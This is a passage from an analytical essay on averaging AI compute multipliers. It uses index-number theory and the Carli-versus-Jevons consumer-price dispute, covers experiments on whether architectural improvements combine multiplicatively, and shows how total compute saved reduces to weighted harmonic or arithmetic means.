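Diewert (2020), in *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory*, proves a more general result for price indices, which can depend on the quantities people buy as well as on prices. Besides chaining, he assumes that the index is positive and continuous, does not depend on units, rises whenever a new price rises, rises k-fold if all new prices rise k-fold, and equals 1 if no price changes. The only formula that meets all these conditions is a geometric mean of price relatives with constant weights, which Konüs and Byushgens published in 1926. With equal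 weights, this is the Jevons formula.

Diewert's proof eliminates the quantities early. Chaining requires the index between two periods to have the form f(p₂, q₂) / f(p₁, q₁), where p stands for prices and q for quantities. If prices are the same in both periods, the index must be 1 whatever the quantities are, so f cannot depend on quantities.

The Dutch statistician Bert Balk reached the same conclusion in 1995 from five axioms and chaining, according to *Motivating the Jevons and Laspeyres indices*, another page in the online guide. The page also explains that if we replace chaining with two other requirements, only two formulas meet both of them as well as the axioms. The first requirement, the product test, is that the change in prices times the change in quantities equals the change in total spending. The second is that averaging in stages, first within groups and then across them,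 gives the same result as averaging all at once. Both are arithmetic formulas that compare the cost of a fixed basket of goods at old and new prices.

Balk also proved that no index can pass the chaining test and the product test while equaling 1 when prices stay the same, as *An impossibility result* reports. The theorem that singles out the geometric mean is therefore only as persuasive as the case for requiring chaining.

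### Weights that change

The theorem also requires the same weights for every comparison, and the economist Irving Fisher objected to that. He thought that comparing 1913 with 1915 required different weights from comparing 1913 with 1914. Diewert thinks constant weights work well if each item's share of spending stays roughly the same, but become unrepresentative if spending shares and prices follow strongly diverging trends.

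Multiplying geometric means can give the wrong total if the weights change between improvements. Suppose the improvements with multipliers (2, 8) and (8, 2) arrive in that order, and the first task has a weight of 3/4 when the first arrives, but the second task has a weight of 3/4 when the second arrives. The weighted geometric mean is 2.83 at each step, so the product is 8. But the combined multiplier is 16 on both tasks, so the correct average is 16 whatever the weights. Updating the weights as users' needs change therefore loses the geometric mean's main advantage.

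Diewert's second theorem lets the weights depend on spending shares in both periods and requires chaining only while the shares stay fixed. Using a result by the mathematician János Aczél, he shows that each item's weight must be a fixed weighted average of its two shares. Adding the time reversal requirement makes it a simple average. The resulting formula, called the Törnqvist index, is still a geometric mean and passes time reversal, but it does not chain when the shares change.

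### Does a single comparison need to pass?

For a single improvement, the case for time reversal is weak, because nobody needs to know the old method's multiplier relative to the new one. The two values of 2.125 are also compatible, because one is the average factor by which A's compute would have to change to match B, and the other is the same average for B matching A. They are misleading only if someone reads them as an overall ranking.

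The case for the geometric mean is much stronger when neither side is a natural baseline. For example, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each lead in a different field. If someone converted these leads into compute multipliers, the arithmetic mean could favour whichever model was not the baseline, and the harmonic mean could favour whichever was.

Chaining is also optional for anyone who measures only one step. The online guide's page on *The tests* describes it as nice to have, but less fundamental than the axioms. A forecaster who combines many steps can avoid needing it by keeping a separate multiplier for each task, multiplying task by task, and averaging only at the end. Chaining becomes essential when only the averages are available, as is often the case with published estimates.

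### Experiments on combining improvements

Multiplying published gains also assumes, however the gains were averaged, that they multiply on each individual task. If one method has a compute multiplier of 2 and another has a multiplier of 3, the two together should have a multiplier of 6. In 2025 two research teams tested this on small language models.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained scaled-down versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They started from a plain model and added one change at a time:

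- layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network to speed up training
- rotary position embeddings (RoPE), a way of encoding the order of words
- FlashAttention, which reorganises the calculation to make better use of a chip's memory

Then they added all three changes together. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, and the multiplier was 50,000 divided by the number of steps the changed model needed to match the plain model's final loss.

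| Change | Multiplier at 50 million parameters | Multiplier at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| RoPE | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Product of the three | 3.65 | 1.92 |
| All three together, as measured | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The measured gains are only 5% and 6% below the products, which may be noise. FlashAttention does the same calculation in less time, so its true multiplier should be 1, and the 1.06 in the table suggests that errors of this size are normal. On this evidence, the three gains multiply almost exactly.

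Gundlach and colleagues got a very different result by working in the opposite direction. They began with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with its older counterpart, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Reverting the activation function increased the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, removing RoPE by 1.44, and reverting where the network normalises its values by 1.87. They then replaced four components at once. Multiplying the individual gains predicts a combined gain of 3.55, but they measured 1.33. For the step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

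These measurements come from fitted scaling curves. Individual training curves give 2.7 instead of 1.33, and 5.9 instead of 7.9. The size of the shortfall is therefore uncertain, but it appears with both methods.

Gundlach and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to a car. A modern car with the engine of a Ford Model T might run worse than a Model T, because its other parts don't suit that engine. Swapping a single modern part for its old version therefore makes the modern part look more valuable than it is.

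Adding components to the old model and removing them from the finished model can give different estimates of their combined gain. Suppose two components have multipliers a and b when we add each one alone to the old model, and a × b × t when we add both, so that t measures their interaction. Adding them separately and multiplying the gains gives ab, which is the true combined gain divided by t. Removing them separately from the finished model gives gains of at and bt, whose product is abt², the true combined gain times t. If the components support each other, t is greater than 1, so the removal experiment overstates the combined gain and the adding experiment understates it.

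This fits both results if the components that Gundlach and colleagues removed support each other and those that Sanderson and colleagues added are nearly independent. A better design for two components would be to run both experiments and take the geometric mean of their products. That gives the right answer, because the geometric mean of ab and abt² is abt.

### Gains that change with scale

In both teams' work, some multipliers depend on model size. The combined gain that Sanderson and colleagues measured fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when they roughly doubled the number of parameters. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by a member of the team, gives the combined gain as about 3.5, which applies only to the smaller model.

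The multipliers for multi-query attention and sparse attention, which both simplify how a model relates each word to earlier ones, rose instead, from 0.67 to 0.93 and from 0.52 to 0.96 respectively. The team takes this as a sign that these methods help only at a large scale. But the figures for the larger model are doubtful. With either method it ended with a lower loss than the plain model, so by the team's own definition both multipliers should be at least 1. The runs also lasted only a twelfth of the roughly 600,000 steps that a full-size model needs.

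Gundlach and colleagues have better evidence, because they trained each type of model at a dozen or more sizes. They found that loss, after subtracting the part that no model can eliminate, falls in proportion to compute^−0.093 for the Transformer and compute^−0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's compute multiplier grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. A hundredfold increase in C therefore makes the multiplier 3.6 times as large, which explains its rise from 7.9 to 29 between the two performance levels they compared. They also tested replacing the optimizer or the four modern components, which hardly changed the exponent for loss.

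They extrapolate the advantage to about 77 at 2017 compute levels. Extrapolating to 2023 and including other improvements, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 over an LSTM. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, this total ranges from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed.

When multipliers depend on scale, comparisons between them can also lose the independence from the baseline that Fleming and Wallace valued. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each word. These models' multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The baseline cancels if we compare all models at one fixed score, but here each year's model reaches a better score than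 the last, and the LSTM's disadvantage grows as scores improve. The geometric mean cannot correct this, because the problem arises even on a single task.

### If gains do not multiply

Part of the argument for the geometric mean still holds despite these experiments. Suppose that, to reach a target score on one task, the old method needs compute C₀, the method with one improvement needs C₁, and the method with a second improvement added needs C₂. The multipliers are C₀/C₁ and C₁/C₂, and their product is C₀/C₂ however the improvements interact. So we can chain multipliers if we measure each improvement on top of the previous one and keep the target score fixed.

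The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this. Dividing 21.7 by 3.55 gives a gain of about 6.1 for the step from the LSTM to the older style of Transformer. Multiplying 6.1 by 1.33, the measured gain from the four newer components together, gives 8.1, close to the measured total of 7.9. Nearly all of the gap between 21.7 and 7.9 therefore came from multiplying the gains that the team had measured separately for those four components.

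When we have only the separate gains, the geometric mean makes it easier to correct the error in the estimated combined gain. Let tᵢ be the combined multiplier on task i divided by the product of the separate multipliers. The geometric mean of the combined multipliers is then the product of the separate geometric means and the geometric mean of the tᵢ. For example, suppose two improvements have multipliers of (2, 8) and (8, 2), and t is 1/4 on the first task and 1 on the second. The combined multipliers are 4 and 16, and their geometric mean is 4 × 4 × 1/2 = 8. The arithmetic mean needs one correction for the interactions and another for the covariance of the separate multipliers across tasks.

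The geometric mean is the only consistent average when separate gains multiply, but not when they combine by some other rule. Suppose one technique saves 30% of a model's training compute by simplifying its attention calculations, and another saves 20% by simplifying the rest. The savings add up to 50%, so multipliers of 1.43 and 1.25 combine to 2, rather than to their product of 1.79. To be consistent under this rule, an average must make the average saving from both techniques together equal the sum of their average savings. The proof above still works if we replace the logarithm with the saving, 1 − 1/m, but it now gives the harmonic mean. If the gains added instead, so that multipliers of 1.5 and 1.3 combined to 1.8, it would give the arithmetic mean.

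Neither team's results settle which rule holds across different tasks, because both measured only the error in predicting general web text.

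## The consumer-price dispute over Carli, Jevons and Dutot

Price statisticians have argued about these means for more than a century and still disagree about how much consistency matters. A statistical office may know how much households spend on bread, but not how they divide that money among brands and shops. It must then combine price relatives without weights into an elementary index, the smallest component of a consumer price index.

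### The formulas and their origins

Diewert, in *Consumer Price Statistics in the UK*, a 2012 report for Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), lists five elementary indices:

| Index | Definition | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Dutot | Average new price divided by average old price | Dutot, a French economist, 1738 |
| Carli | Arithmetic mean of the price relatives | Carli, an Italian economist, 1764 |
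| Jevons | Geometric mean of the price relatives | Jevons, an English economist, 1865 |
| Harmonic | Harmonic mean of the price relatives | Jevons, in passing, 1865; Coggeshall, 1887 |
| CSWD | Geometric mean of the Carli and harmonic indices | Fisher, 1922 |

The CSWD index is √(A × H) applied to price relatives. Fisher derived it by correcting the Carli index. The harmonic index is the reciprocal of the Carli index calculated backwards, with the new period as the base. Fisher saw no reason to prefer either direction, so he took the geometric mean of the two indices. The formula is named after Carruthers, Sellwood, Ward and Dalén, who proposed it again in 1980 and 1992.

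Diewert tried all five formulas on invented prices for six items. Between the first period and the eighth, the most expensive item fell from 10 to 7.5, and the others, which started between 0.2 and 1.5, mostly rose. The six price relatives were 0.75, 2.5, 2, 1, 3.6 and 0.9:

| Index | Value in period 8 |
|---|---|
| Carli | 1.79 |
| CSWD | 1.53 |
| Jevons | 1.52 |
| Harmonic | 1.30 |
| Dutot | 1.00 |

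The Dutot index shows no change because the expensive item's price fell by 2.5 and the other five prices rose by a total of 2.5. Of the remaining four indices, Carli is the highest and the harmonic index the lowest, as they always are. When the price relatives are close together, Carli is above Jevons by about half their variance, and the harmonic index is below Jevons by about the same amount. This approximation was fairly accurate even for these scattered prices. Averaged over periods 2 to 8, it predicted gaps of 10.7 percentage points, and the actual gaps were 12.0 for Carli and 9.9 for the harmonic index.

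### The price bounce

Suppose two shops both sell coffee at a price of 1. The first doubles its price and the second halves it, and a month later both return to 1.

| Index | From (1, 1) to (2, 1/2) | Back to (1, 1) | Two steps chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carli | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5625 |
| Harmonic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Dutot | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Jevons | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CSWD | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The chained Carli index rises 56%, although both prices are back where they started. If the shops kept this up for a year and statisticians chained the index every month, it would reach 1.25¹², or about 14.6.

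Real prices also bounce, and Dalén (1991) names three causes in *Computing elementary aggregates in the Swedish consumer price index*: seasonal changes in the price of fresh food, short sales campaigns, and the replacement of discontinued items, especially clothes. White cabbage was the worst case, with price relatives ranging from 0.23 to 7 in one month.

Sweden briefly used Carli for part of its consumer price index in early 1990, because the formula is simple and officials thought its bias negligible. Dalén then recalculated the index for September 1990 (September 1989 = 100) with Carli and got 110.63, compared with the published 109.98. The choice of formula affected only about 45% of the index, so the gap within that part was about 1.4 percentage points.

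Sweden replaced Carli with its own formula, which divides each item's two prices by their average before adding them up. In the coffee example, this formula gives exactly 1 at each step.

The size of the error depends on how often statisticians chain the index. A direct Carli index compares March with January and ignores February, so in the coffee example it returns to 1. Britain's Retail Prices Index (RPI) uses only the direct version, with January as the base month. Leyland (2024) therefore calls it a myth that British use of Carli turned every price bounce into inflation, in *Elementary Index Formulae*, a draft paper for the panels that advise on British price statistics.

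This defence is right about price bounces within a year, but British statisticians start a new comparison each January and multiply the yearly results together. If the coffee prices are (1, 1) in one January, (2, 1/2) in the next and (1, 1) in the one after that, the chained index is again 1.5625. January is also a month of sales, with different items on offer each year. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Elementary aggregate formula*, European law effectively prohibits Carli in the EU's harmonised consumer price index because linking the yearly indices causes drift.

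### Choosing a formula by tests

Levell (2014), in *Is the Carli index flawed?*, describes three ways of choosing an elementary index: checking its formal properties, treating it as an estimate from a sample, and asking what it implies about the cost of living. These approaches can lead to different choices of index.

Jevons clearly does best on formal properties, passing all twelve tests in Diewert's report. Besides the failures already described, Carli, the harmonic index and CSWD all fail a test about shops that exchange prices. Diewert considers the failure of time reversal serious because the error has a predictable direction, upwards for Carli and downwards for the harmonic index.

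Dalén's test about exchanged prices requires that the index not move if two shops swap their prices for the same coffee. Diewert calls this test "suspect", because coffee in a convenient shop and coffee in a remote one are different products. Levell proposes a weaker version that avoids the objection. If shops swap prices and later swap back, the chained index should end at 1. Carli fails this too. With prices of 1 and 1.25, it rises by 2.5% at each swap and by 5.06% over both.

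The mathematicians Eichhorn and Voeller, who developed much of the modern test approach, did not consider the time reversal test indispensable. Levell also points out that the RPI would fail the test whichever elementary formula it used, because the formulas at its higher levels fail it. Replacing Carli would reduce the RPI's upward bias without making the index pass the test.

A further complaint is that the choice of tests decides the winner. Leyland describes a little-known test that Carli passes and Jevons fails. Split the price relatives into two groups, calculate an index for each, and average the two, weighting each by its number of prices. The result should be the same as without the split. Take relatives of 1 and 4 in one group and 1 and 1 in the other:

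- Carli gives 2.5 and 1, which average 1.75, the same as for all four together.
- Jevons gives 2 and 1, which average 1.5, but for all four together it gives 1.41.

This is a weaker point against Jevons than it seems, because the test assumes that the groups' indices are combined with an arithmetic mean. Combining 2 and 1 with a geometric mean gives 1.41, and the discrepancy disappears. The test still matters for an index like Britain's, which uses arithmetic averages at its higher levels.

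### Choosing a formula by sampling

In the sampling approach, the statistician first decides which average over all purchases to estimate, then looks for the formula that best estimates it from a limited number of prices.

The main argument for Carli comes from here. Let item i have an old price pᵢ, a new price Pᵢ, and a quantity qᵢ that people bought in the old period. Its share of old spending is pᵢqᵢ / Σpq. If statisticians pick items at random with probabilities equal to these shares, the expected price relative is

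Σ (pᵢqᵢ / Σpq) × (Pᵢ / pᵢ) = ΣPᵢqᵢ / Σpᵢqᵢ

Suppose items are drawn with probability proportional to the money spent on them in the old period. The old prices then cancel, and the expected price ratio is the cost of the old basket at new prices divided by its cost at old prices. This is the Laspeyres index, the standard fixed-basket formula. Carli averages the price ratios of several draws, and that average has the same expected value as a single draw, so Carli is an unbiased estimate of the index at any sample size. Dutot has a similar justification if the probabilities are proportional to quantities bought instead of money spent.

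Under the same spending-based sampling, Jevons estimates a geometric mean weighted by spending shares, but in small samples its estimate is too high on average. Suppose half of all spending goes on items whose price doubles and half on items whose price halves, so the true geometric mean is 1. A sample of one item gives either 2 or 1/2, which average 1.25. A sample of two gives 2, 1, 1 or 1/2 with equal probability, which average 1.125. With ten items the average is 1.024. If price relatives are lognormal and their logarithms have standard deviation s, the expected value for a sample of n items is too high by a factor of exp(s²/(2n)), which approaches 1 as n grows.

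This bias could be large for compute multipliers. If a typical multiplier lies within a factor of 10 of the geometric mean, then s is 2.3, and the geometric mean of four random tasks is on average almost twice the true value. With ten tasks, it is on average 30% too high. The bias does not affect the average logarithm, so someone who combines many small samples can avoid it by averaging the logarithms and converting back only at the end.

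Jevons is too low when the target is an arithmetic mean. Levell notes that it can still be a better estimator than Carli, because its results vary less from sample to sample. Estimators are usually compared by mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Carli's variance falls as the sample grows, so its lack of bias should matter more in large samples.

Levell compared Carli and Jevons using records of British households' grocery shopping from January to October 2010, with 518 alcohol prices and 2,319 bread prices in each month. For sample sizes from 20 to 200, he drew 30,000 random samples, calculated both indices, and measured their error against the spending-weighted arithmetic mean for the whole set. For alcohol, Jevons had the lower error in every month. For bread, Carli was better in June at every sample size, and Jevons was better in February, May and July. Changing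 the base month also changed the results.

Carli's theoretical lack of bias did not apply here because the samples gave every item the same chance of selection, while the target gave more weight to items on which people spent more. Both formulas were therefore biased, and larger samples did not help. ONS researchers had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about alcohol, using data from 2003 to 2011. Neither study settles the question for official indices, whose compilers choose many items by judgment instead of at random.

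Diewert derives Jevons by assuming instead that every price rises by the same factor, times a random error. Fitting this model by least squares in logarithms gives the Jevons index as the estimate of the common factor. Levell objects that a plausible model of how prices move does not determine which average we want. If we want the arithmetic mean of the price relatives, Carli estimates it without bias even when Diewert's model is true.

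### Choosing a formula by what shoppers do

Economists usually want a price index to measure the change in the cost of living, meaning how much more money a household needs to be as well off as before. That amount depends on whether shoppers switch to products that have become relatively cheaper.

Suppose a household spends 50 euros on each of two brands of coffee, both at 1 euro a packet. One brand goes up to 2 euros and the other drops to 50 cents. If the household keeps buying 50 packets of each, it needs 125 euros, 1.25 times as much as before, which matches Carli. If it keeps spending half its coffee money on each brand, 100 euros buys 25 packets of the first and 100 of the second. Economists model such a household's satisfaction by the square root of the product of the two quantities. This is 50 both before and after the price changes, so the household needs no extra money, which matches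 Jevons.

This reasoning changed the American consumer price index. The US Senate Finance Committee had asked the Boskin Commission to study whether the index overstated inflation, which would make the government overpay on social security. In 1996 the commission recommended replacing the Carli-like formula at the lowest level of the index with a geometric mean. Dalton, Greenlees and Stewart (1998), writing for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, justified the change by arguing that the new formula would better account for substitution by consumers.

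The Bureau of Labor Statistics began using the geometric mean in the CPI in January 1999, for categories that make up about 61% of spending. The bureau's *New CPI estimator expected to lower inflation rate by 0.2 percent* (1999) bases its forecast on an experimental index that used the geometric mean throughout.

Diewert agrees with the Americans about the formula but rejects their reason for using it. An unweighted Jevons index matches the cost of living of shoppers with constant spending shares only if the sample reflects those shares, and statisticians use an elementary index because they do not know the shares. He thinks including the economic argument in the international manual on consumer price indices was probably a mistake.

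Levell tries to rescue the case for Jevons with the principle of maximum entropy, under which we assume no more than we know. If we know nothing about spending shares, we should assume they are equal across goods in both periods. That means shoppers keep their shares constant when prices change, which leads to Jevons.

The conclusion depends on what we treat as unknown. If we know nothing about quantities and assume they are equal in both periods, shoppers do not substitute at all, and we get Dutot. Equal spending shares are a better assumption, because quantities depend on the choice of units. But this is still an assumption about behaviour, and not knowing the shares is not evidence that they are equal. Levell himself accepts that Carli may suit categories where people cannot easily substitute, such as medicines.

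### Two inflation rates in Britain

Britain is the clearest example of how the choice of formula affects an index. It publishes both the RPI, which dates from 1947, and the Consumer Prices Index (CPI), which follows European rules. According to the UK Statistics Authority, in 2012 the RPI used Carli for 27% of its weight and Dutot for 29%, while the CPI used Jevons for 63% and Dutot for 5%. The rest of each index used weights for individual prices or other formulas.

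The resulting difference in inflation, called the formula effect, averaged 0.5 percentage points a year from 2005 to 2009. It was about 0.9 points from 2010, and Levell attributes almost all of the increase to a change in how the ONS collected clothing prices.

Leyland explains that the EU's statistical office had noticed that British clothing prices in the CPI were falling, unlike those in other countries. A typical garment arrives at full price, goes on sale and then disappears from the shops. When price collectors judged its replacement too different to compare, they treated the new garment's full price as equivalent to the old one's final sale price, so the index recorded each markdown but not the return to full price.

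To correct this, the ONS told collectors to accept more replacements as comparable and to stop avoiding garments that were on sale in January, the base month. The share of sale prices in the January sample rose from about 12% to 18% in 2010 and 22% in 2011.

A simplified example shows why this affected Carli most. Suppose 100 garments have the same normal price, some are at half price in January, and all are back at full price by spring:

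| On sale in January | Carli | Jevons | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 100 | 1.120 | 1.087 | 3.3 |
| 22 of 100 | 1.220 | 1.165 | 5.5 |

The ONS had considered the changes so minor that it did not test them first, but the formula effect for clothing averaged 6 percentage points in 2012. Leyland suggests that the ONS skipped testing partly because it had just moved from London to Newport and kept only 12–15% of its staff.

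In 2010 the government decided to raise public-sector pensions and some benefits in line with the CPI instead of the RPI, which saved it money and made people suspicious of the lower CPI figure. The ONS asked Diewert for his report and in late 2012 held a public consultation on replacing Carli. More than 400 people responded, and an overwhelming majority wanted no change.

The ONS left the RPI unchanged and in March 2013 began publishing a second version, RPIJ, with Jevons in place of Carli. The RPI lost its status as an official "national statistic", both because it used Carli and because the ONS had frozen its methods. From 1998 to 2013, average inflation was 2.9% a year on the RPI and 2.5% on RPIJ. Compounded over 15 years, that difference makes a payment linked to the RPI about 6% higher than one linked to RPIJ.

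Levell supported the ONS. In his view, the tests and the economic argument favour Jevons, but the sampling evidence does not clearly favour either formula.

The RPI survives partly for legal reasons. Some government bonds issued before mid-2002 promise payments linked to it, so until the last of them matures in 2030, the ONS needs the finance minister's consent for any fundamental change that would materially lower the index. In 2020 the UK Statistics Authority decided that from 2030 the RPI will use the same methods as CPIH, a version of the CPI that includes owner-occupiers' housing costs. This was still the plan when Leyland wrote in September 2024, and she expected the argument to flare up again as 2030 approached.

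### The case for Carli

Few statisticians want to use Carli everywhere. Leyland thinks it is clearly unsuitable for clothing as Britain samples it, but that the direct version does not deserve all the criticism. Carli's defenders have four main arguments besides its accuracy under the right sampling.

The oldest objection to the geometric (Jevons) index is that an index should measure the cost of a fixed basket. The economist Roy Allen wrote in 1975, "The geometric index does not make economic sense; the arithmetic index does." British and EU price indices are meant to track a fixed basket rather than the cost of living, so it seems inconsistent for them to allow for substitution.

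But a geometric mean is a little closer to a fixed basket than Allen implied. *A New Functional Form for Price Indexes' Elementary Aggregates* (Reinsdorf, 1994) describes a basket index that closely approximates it, in which the quantity of each item is inversely proportional to its average price over the period. In the coffee example, this basket contains twice as many packets of the brand that got cheaper, and its cost does not change. Nobody can choose this basket in advance, though, because its quantities depend on the new prices.

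The second argument is that Jevons has outliers of its own. Leyland gives three examples with four products each, and calculating all three indices for each of them gives:

| What happens | Carli | Jevons | Dutot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap product rises from 1 to 6 and the others hardly move | 2.27 | 1.59 | 1.31 |
| One product falls from 4.5 to 0.5 and the others rise by 12–45% | 0.97 | 0.68 | 1.01 |
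| An expensive product falls from 10 to 9.5 and the others rise by 0–10% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

Carli is sensitive to very high price relatives, Jevons to very low ones, and Dutot to items that are expensive at the start. If a single price drops to zero, as when a council makes parking free, the Jevons index is zero too. The Royal Statistical Society concludes that the choice of formula should depend on the data.

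The third is that shoppers do not simply react to prices. Leyland cites the economist Mark Courtney, who points out that popular brands can become more expensive because people want them. He argues that where demand drives prices this way, Carli understates inflation less than the other formulas do. ONS research also failed to support the idea that shoppers substitute as Jevons implies.

The last argument for Carli is public trust. A government committee on the RPI argued in 1986 that the index should seem reasonable to "the man in the street" as well as to experts. People can follow an average of price changes more easily than an nth root, and they notice when the less familiar formula reduces their pensions. This is a good reason to be open about formulas, but it isn't evidence that Carli gives the right number.

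International practice is also weaker evidence against Carli than it looks. Canada abandoned Carli in 1978, and Luxembourg, Australia, Italy and Switzerland followed between 1996 and 2000. By 2012 no other country in an ONS survey of European price indices was using it. But several countries had adopted Jevons because of the substitution argument that Diewert rejects. The EU's rules were also meant to make price indices comparable, because countries wishing to join the euro had to keep inflation within 1.5 percentage points of the average of the three best performers.

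### Translating the dispute to compute

Take again the method that lowers one compute requirement from 10 units to 5 and another from 8 to 1, for multipliers of 2 and 8. Each price formula implies an average multiplier:

| Formula applied to the requirements | Average multiplier it implies | Value here | Error when reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carli | Harmonic mean | 3.2 | Gain too low |
| Harmonic | Arithmetic mean | 5 | Gain too high |
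| Jevons | Geometric mean | 4 | None |
| CSWD | √(A × H) | 4 | None |
| Dutot | Old total divided by new total | 3 | None |

The reversal objection to Carli therefore counts against both the harmonic and the arithmetic mean of multipliers, which err in opposite directions. In terms of multipliers, Carli's critics and defenders mostly disagree about whether to use the harmonic or the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean of multipliers corresponds to the harmonic price index, which almost nobody in price statistics defends on its own. It therefore has the least support from this literature, although it looks like the natural choice to most people.

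These results are pure arithmetic and hold for any positive numbers. The other arguments rely on facts about shopping that may not be true of compute.

Prices bounce up and down, whereas developers rarely abandon a better method and then adopt it again. The closest equivalent for compute multipliers is measurement error. Suppose a method has no effect on any of ten tasks, but errors double five of the measured multipliers and halve the other five. The arithmetic mean is 1.25, the harmonic mean 0.8 and the geometric mean 1. Errors of about 6%, like the one for FlashAttention, raise the arithmetic mean by only 0.2%. A typical error of a factor of 10, which is possible for an extrapolated multiplier, raises it 14-fold. Errors cancel in the geometric mean only if they are as likely to multiply a result by a given factor as to divide it by that factor.

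Diewert's regression argument treats differences between price relatives as random noise around a single rate of inflation. That assumption might suit small improvements to an optimizer, but it does not suit InstructGPT, whose multipliers differ mainly because OpenAI trained it for some tasks and not others.

The Carli index's lack of bias depends on sampling items in proportion to spending. The equivalent for compute multipliers would be to choose tasks in proportion to the compute they required under the old method. Benchmark designers instead choose tasks because they are interesting, difficult or easy to grade, so this argument does not show that the harmonic mean of multipliers is unbiased unless the tasks are explicitly weighted.

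Shoppers can substitute one brand of coffee for another because both do the same job, but a translation agency cannot substitute mathematics for translation, even if mathematics is cheaper. Some users and developers may shift their efforts towards tasks where a new method helps most, but showing this requires evidence from AI use rather than shopping data.

A household buys bread and coffee separately, so their costs add up. But if a developer trains one model for both translation and mathematics, adding the compute requirements of the two tasks counts some compute twice.

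Price statisticians often work with relatives close to 1, where the formulas differ by a few points. Reinsdorf, who worked at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, wrote that a tenfold price rise would certainly be rejected from the American index as an outlier. Compute multipliers above 10 are common. The rule that the gap is about half the variance is an approximation for small differences, so it is unreliable for multipliers as widely spread as Minerva's.

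A consumer price can fall to zero, as when parking becomes free, but no useful model requires zero compute. A price relative of zero can still arise if the old method can never reach the target score, because its compute requirement is then infinite. One such task makes the arithmetic and geometric means of the multipliers infinite. The harmonic mean, which corresponds to the Carli formula that price statisticians have mostly abandoned, stays finite. For multipliers of 2, 8 and infinity, it is 3 / (1/2 + 1/8 + 0), or 4.8.

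## Total compute saved and substitution between tasks

Price statisticians average price relatives because they rarely know how much people buy. A company that runs AI models can often measure how much compute each task uses, so it can add up the compute used under the old and new methods and divide one total by the other. The result is a weighted mean of the multipliers, and the type of mean depends on whether the weights are each task's compute under the old method or the new one.

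### Adding up the bill

The calculation requires each task to use its own compute. This holds for running models, because each additional page translated or problem solved takes additional operations. It also holds for training a separate model for each task, but not for a single training run that teaches one model every skill.

The relevant multiplier for running models is the factor by which a method cuts the operations needed per page or problem. This can be very different from the training multiplier. Majority voting raised Minerva's estimated training multiplier on MATH by a factor of about 700, but it also increases the compute needed per answer because the model solves each problem many times.

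Let Cᵢ be the compute that task i used under the old method. If the company does the same work to the same standard, the task now uses Cᵢ/mᵢ, and the bill falls by a factor of

R = ΣCᵢ / Σ(Cᵢ/mᵢ)

Let wᵢ = Cᵢ/ΣC be the task's share of the old bill. Dividing the top and bottom by ΣC gives

R = 1 / Σ(wᵢ/mᵢ)

This is the harmonic mean of the multipliers, weighted by old compute shares. Now let Nᵢ = Cᵢ/mᵢ be the task's new compute and vᵢ = Nᵢ/ΣN its share of the new bill. Since Cᵢ = mᵢNᵢ,

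R = ΣmᵢNᵢ / ΣNᵢ = Σvᵢmᵢ

So the same number is also the arithmetic mean, weighted by new compute shares. Here is an example with two tasks:

| Task | Old compute | Multiplier | New compute | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 90 | 2 | 45 | 90% | 99.8% |
| Mathematics | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Total | 100 | | 45.1 | 100% | 100% |

Total compute falls by a factor of 100/45.1, or 2.2. The harmonic mean weighted by old compute shares and the arithmetic mean weighted by new shares both equal 2.2. With the weights swapped, the arithmetic mean is 11.8 and the harmonic mean is 2.0.

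The unweighted means are 51 (arithmetic), 14.1 (geometric) and 3.9 (harmonic). All three are too high for this company because they give mathematics half of the weight. The harmonic mean would be right for a company that had split its old compute equally between the tasks, because its total compute for the same work would fall by a factor of 3.9. The arithmetic mean would be right for a company that splits its new compute equally, because every 2 units now do work that used to take 2 + 100 = 102 units, a 51-fold gain.

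Even if mathematics needed no compute, the total could not fall below the 45 units that translation still needs, so the multiplier of 100 saves almost as much compute here as an infinite one would. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper on programs that only partly benefit from parallel processors. In *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, Nematallah (2026) derives the weighted harmonic mean as a general version of that law, in which each part of a program can speed up by a different factor.

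### Units and the Dutot formula

The ratio of totals resembles an inverted Dutot formula, so it also depends on the units in which work is counted if an analyst adds up the compute used per item. Suppose translating a page used to take 9 units of compute and now takes 4.5, while solving a problem used to take 10 and now takes 0.1. The ratio of the sums is 19/4.6, or 4.1. If the analyst counts translation in batches of ten pages instead, the ratio for the same method is 100/45.1, or 2.2.

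Using the company's actual total compute avoids this problem. If it translates ten pages for every problem it solves, translation accounts for 90% of the old total whether the company counts pages or batches of ten, because a batch takes ten times as much compute as a page but there are a tenth as many. The terms can also be added because they all count the same operations. Diewert (2018), in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*, makes a similar point about closely related products in a shop, whose quantities it makes sense to add because they usually have a common unit, such as weight, volume or a standard package.

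If one task runs on more expensive chips than another, the company should add up money instead of operations. The total is also useful only if the mix of tasks is realistic. In a benchmark suite with 500 translation questions and 50 mathematics questions, the total depends on how many questions of each type the designers happened to write.

### The benchmarking case against the geometric mean

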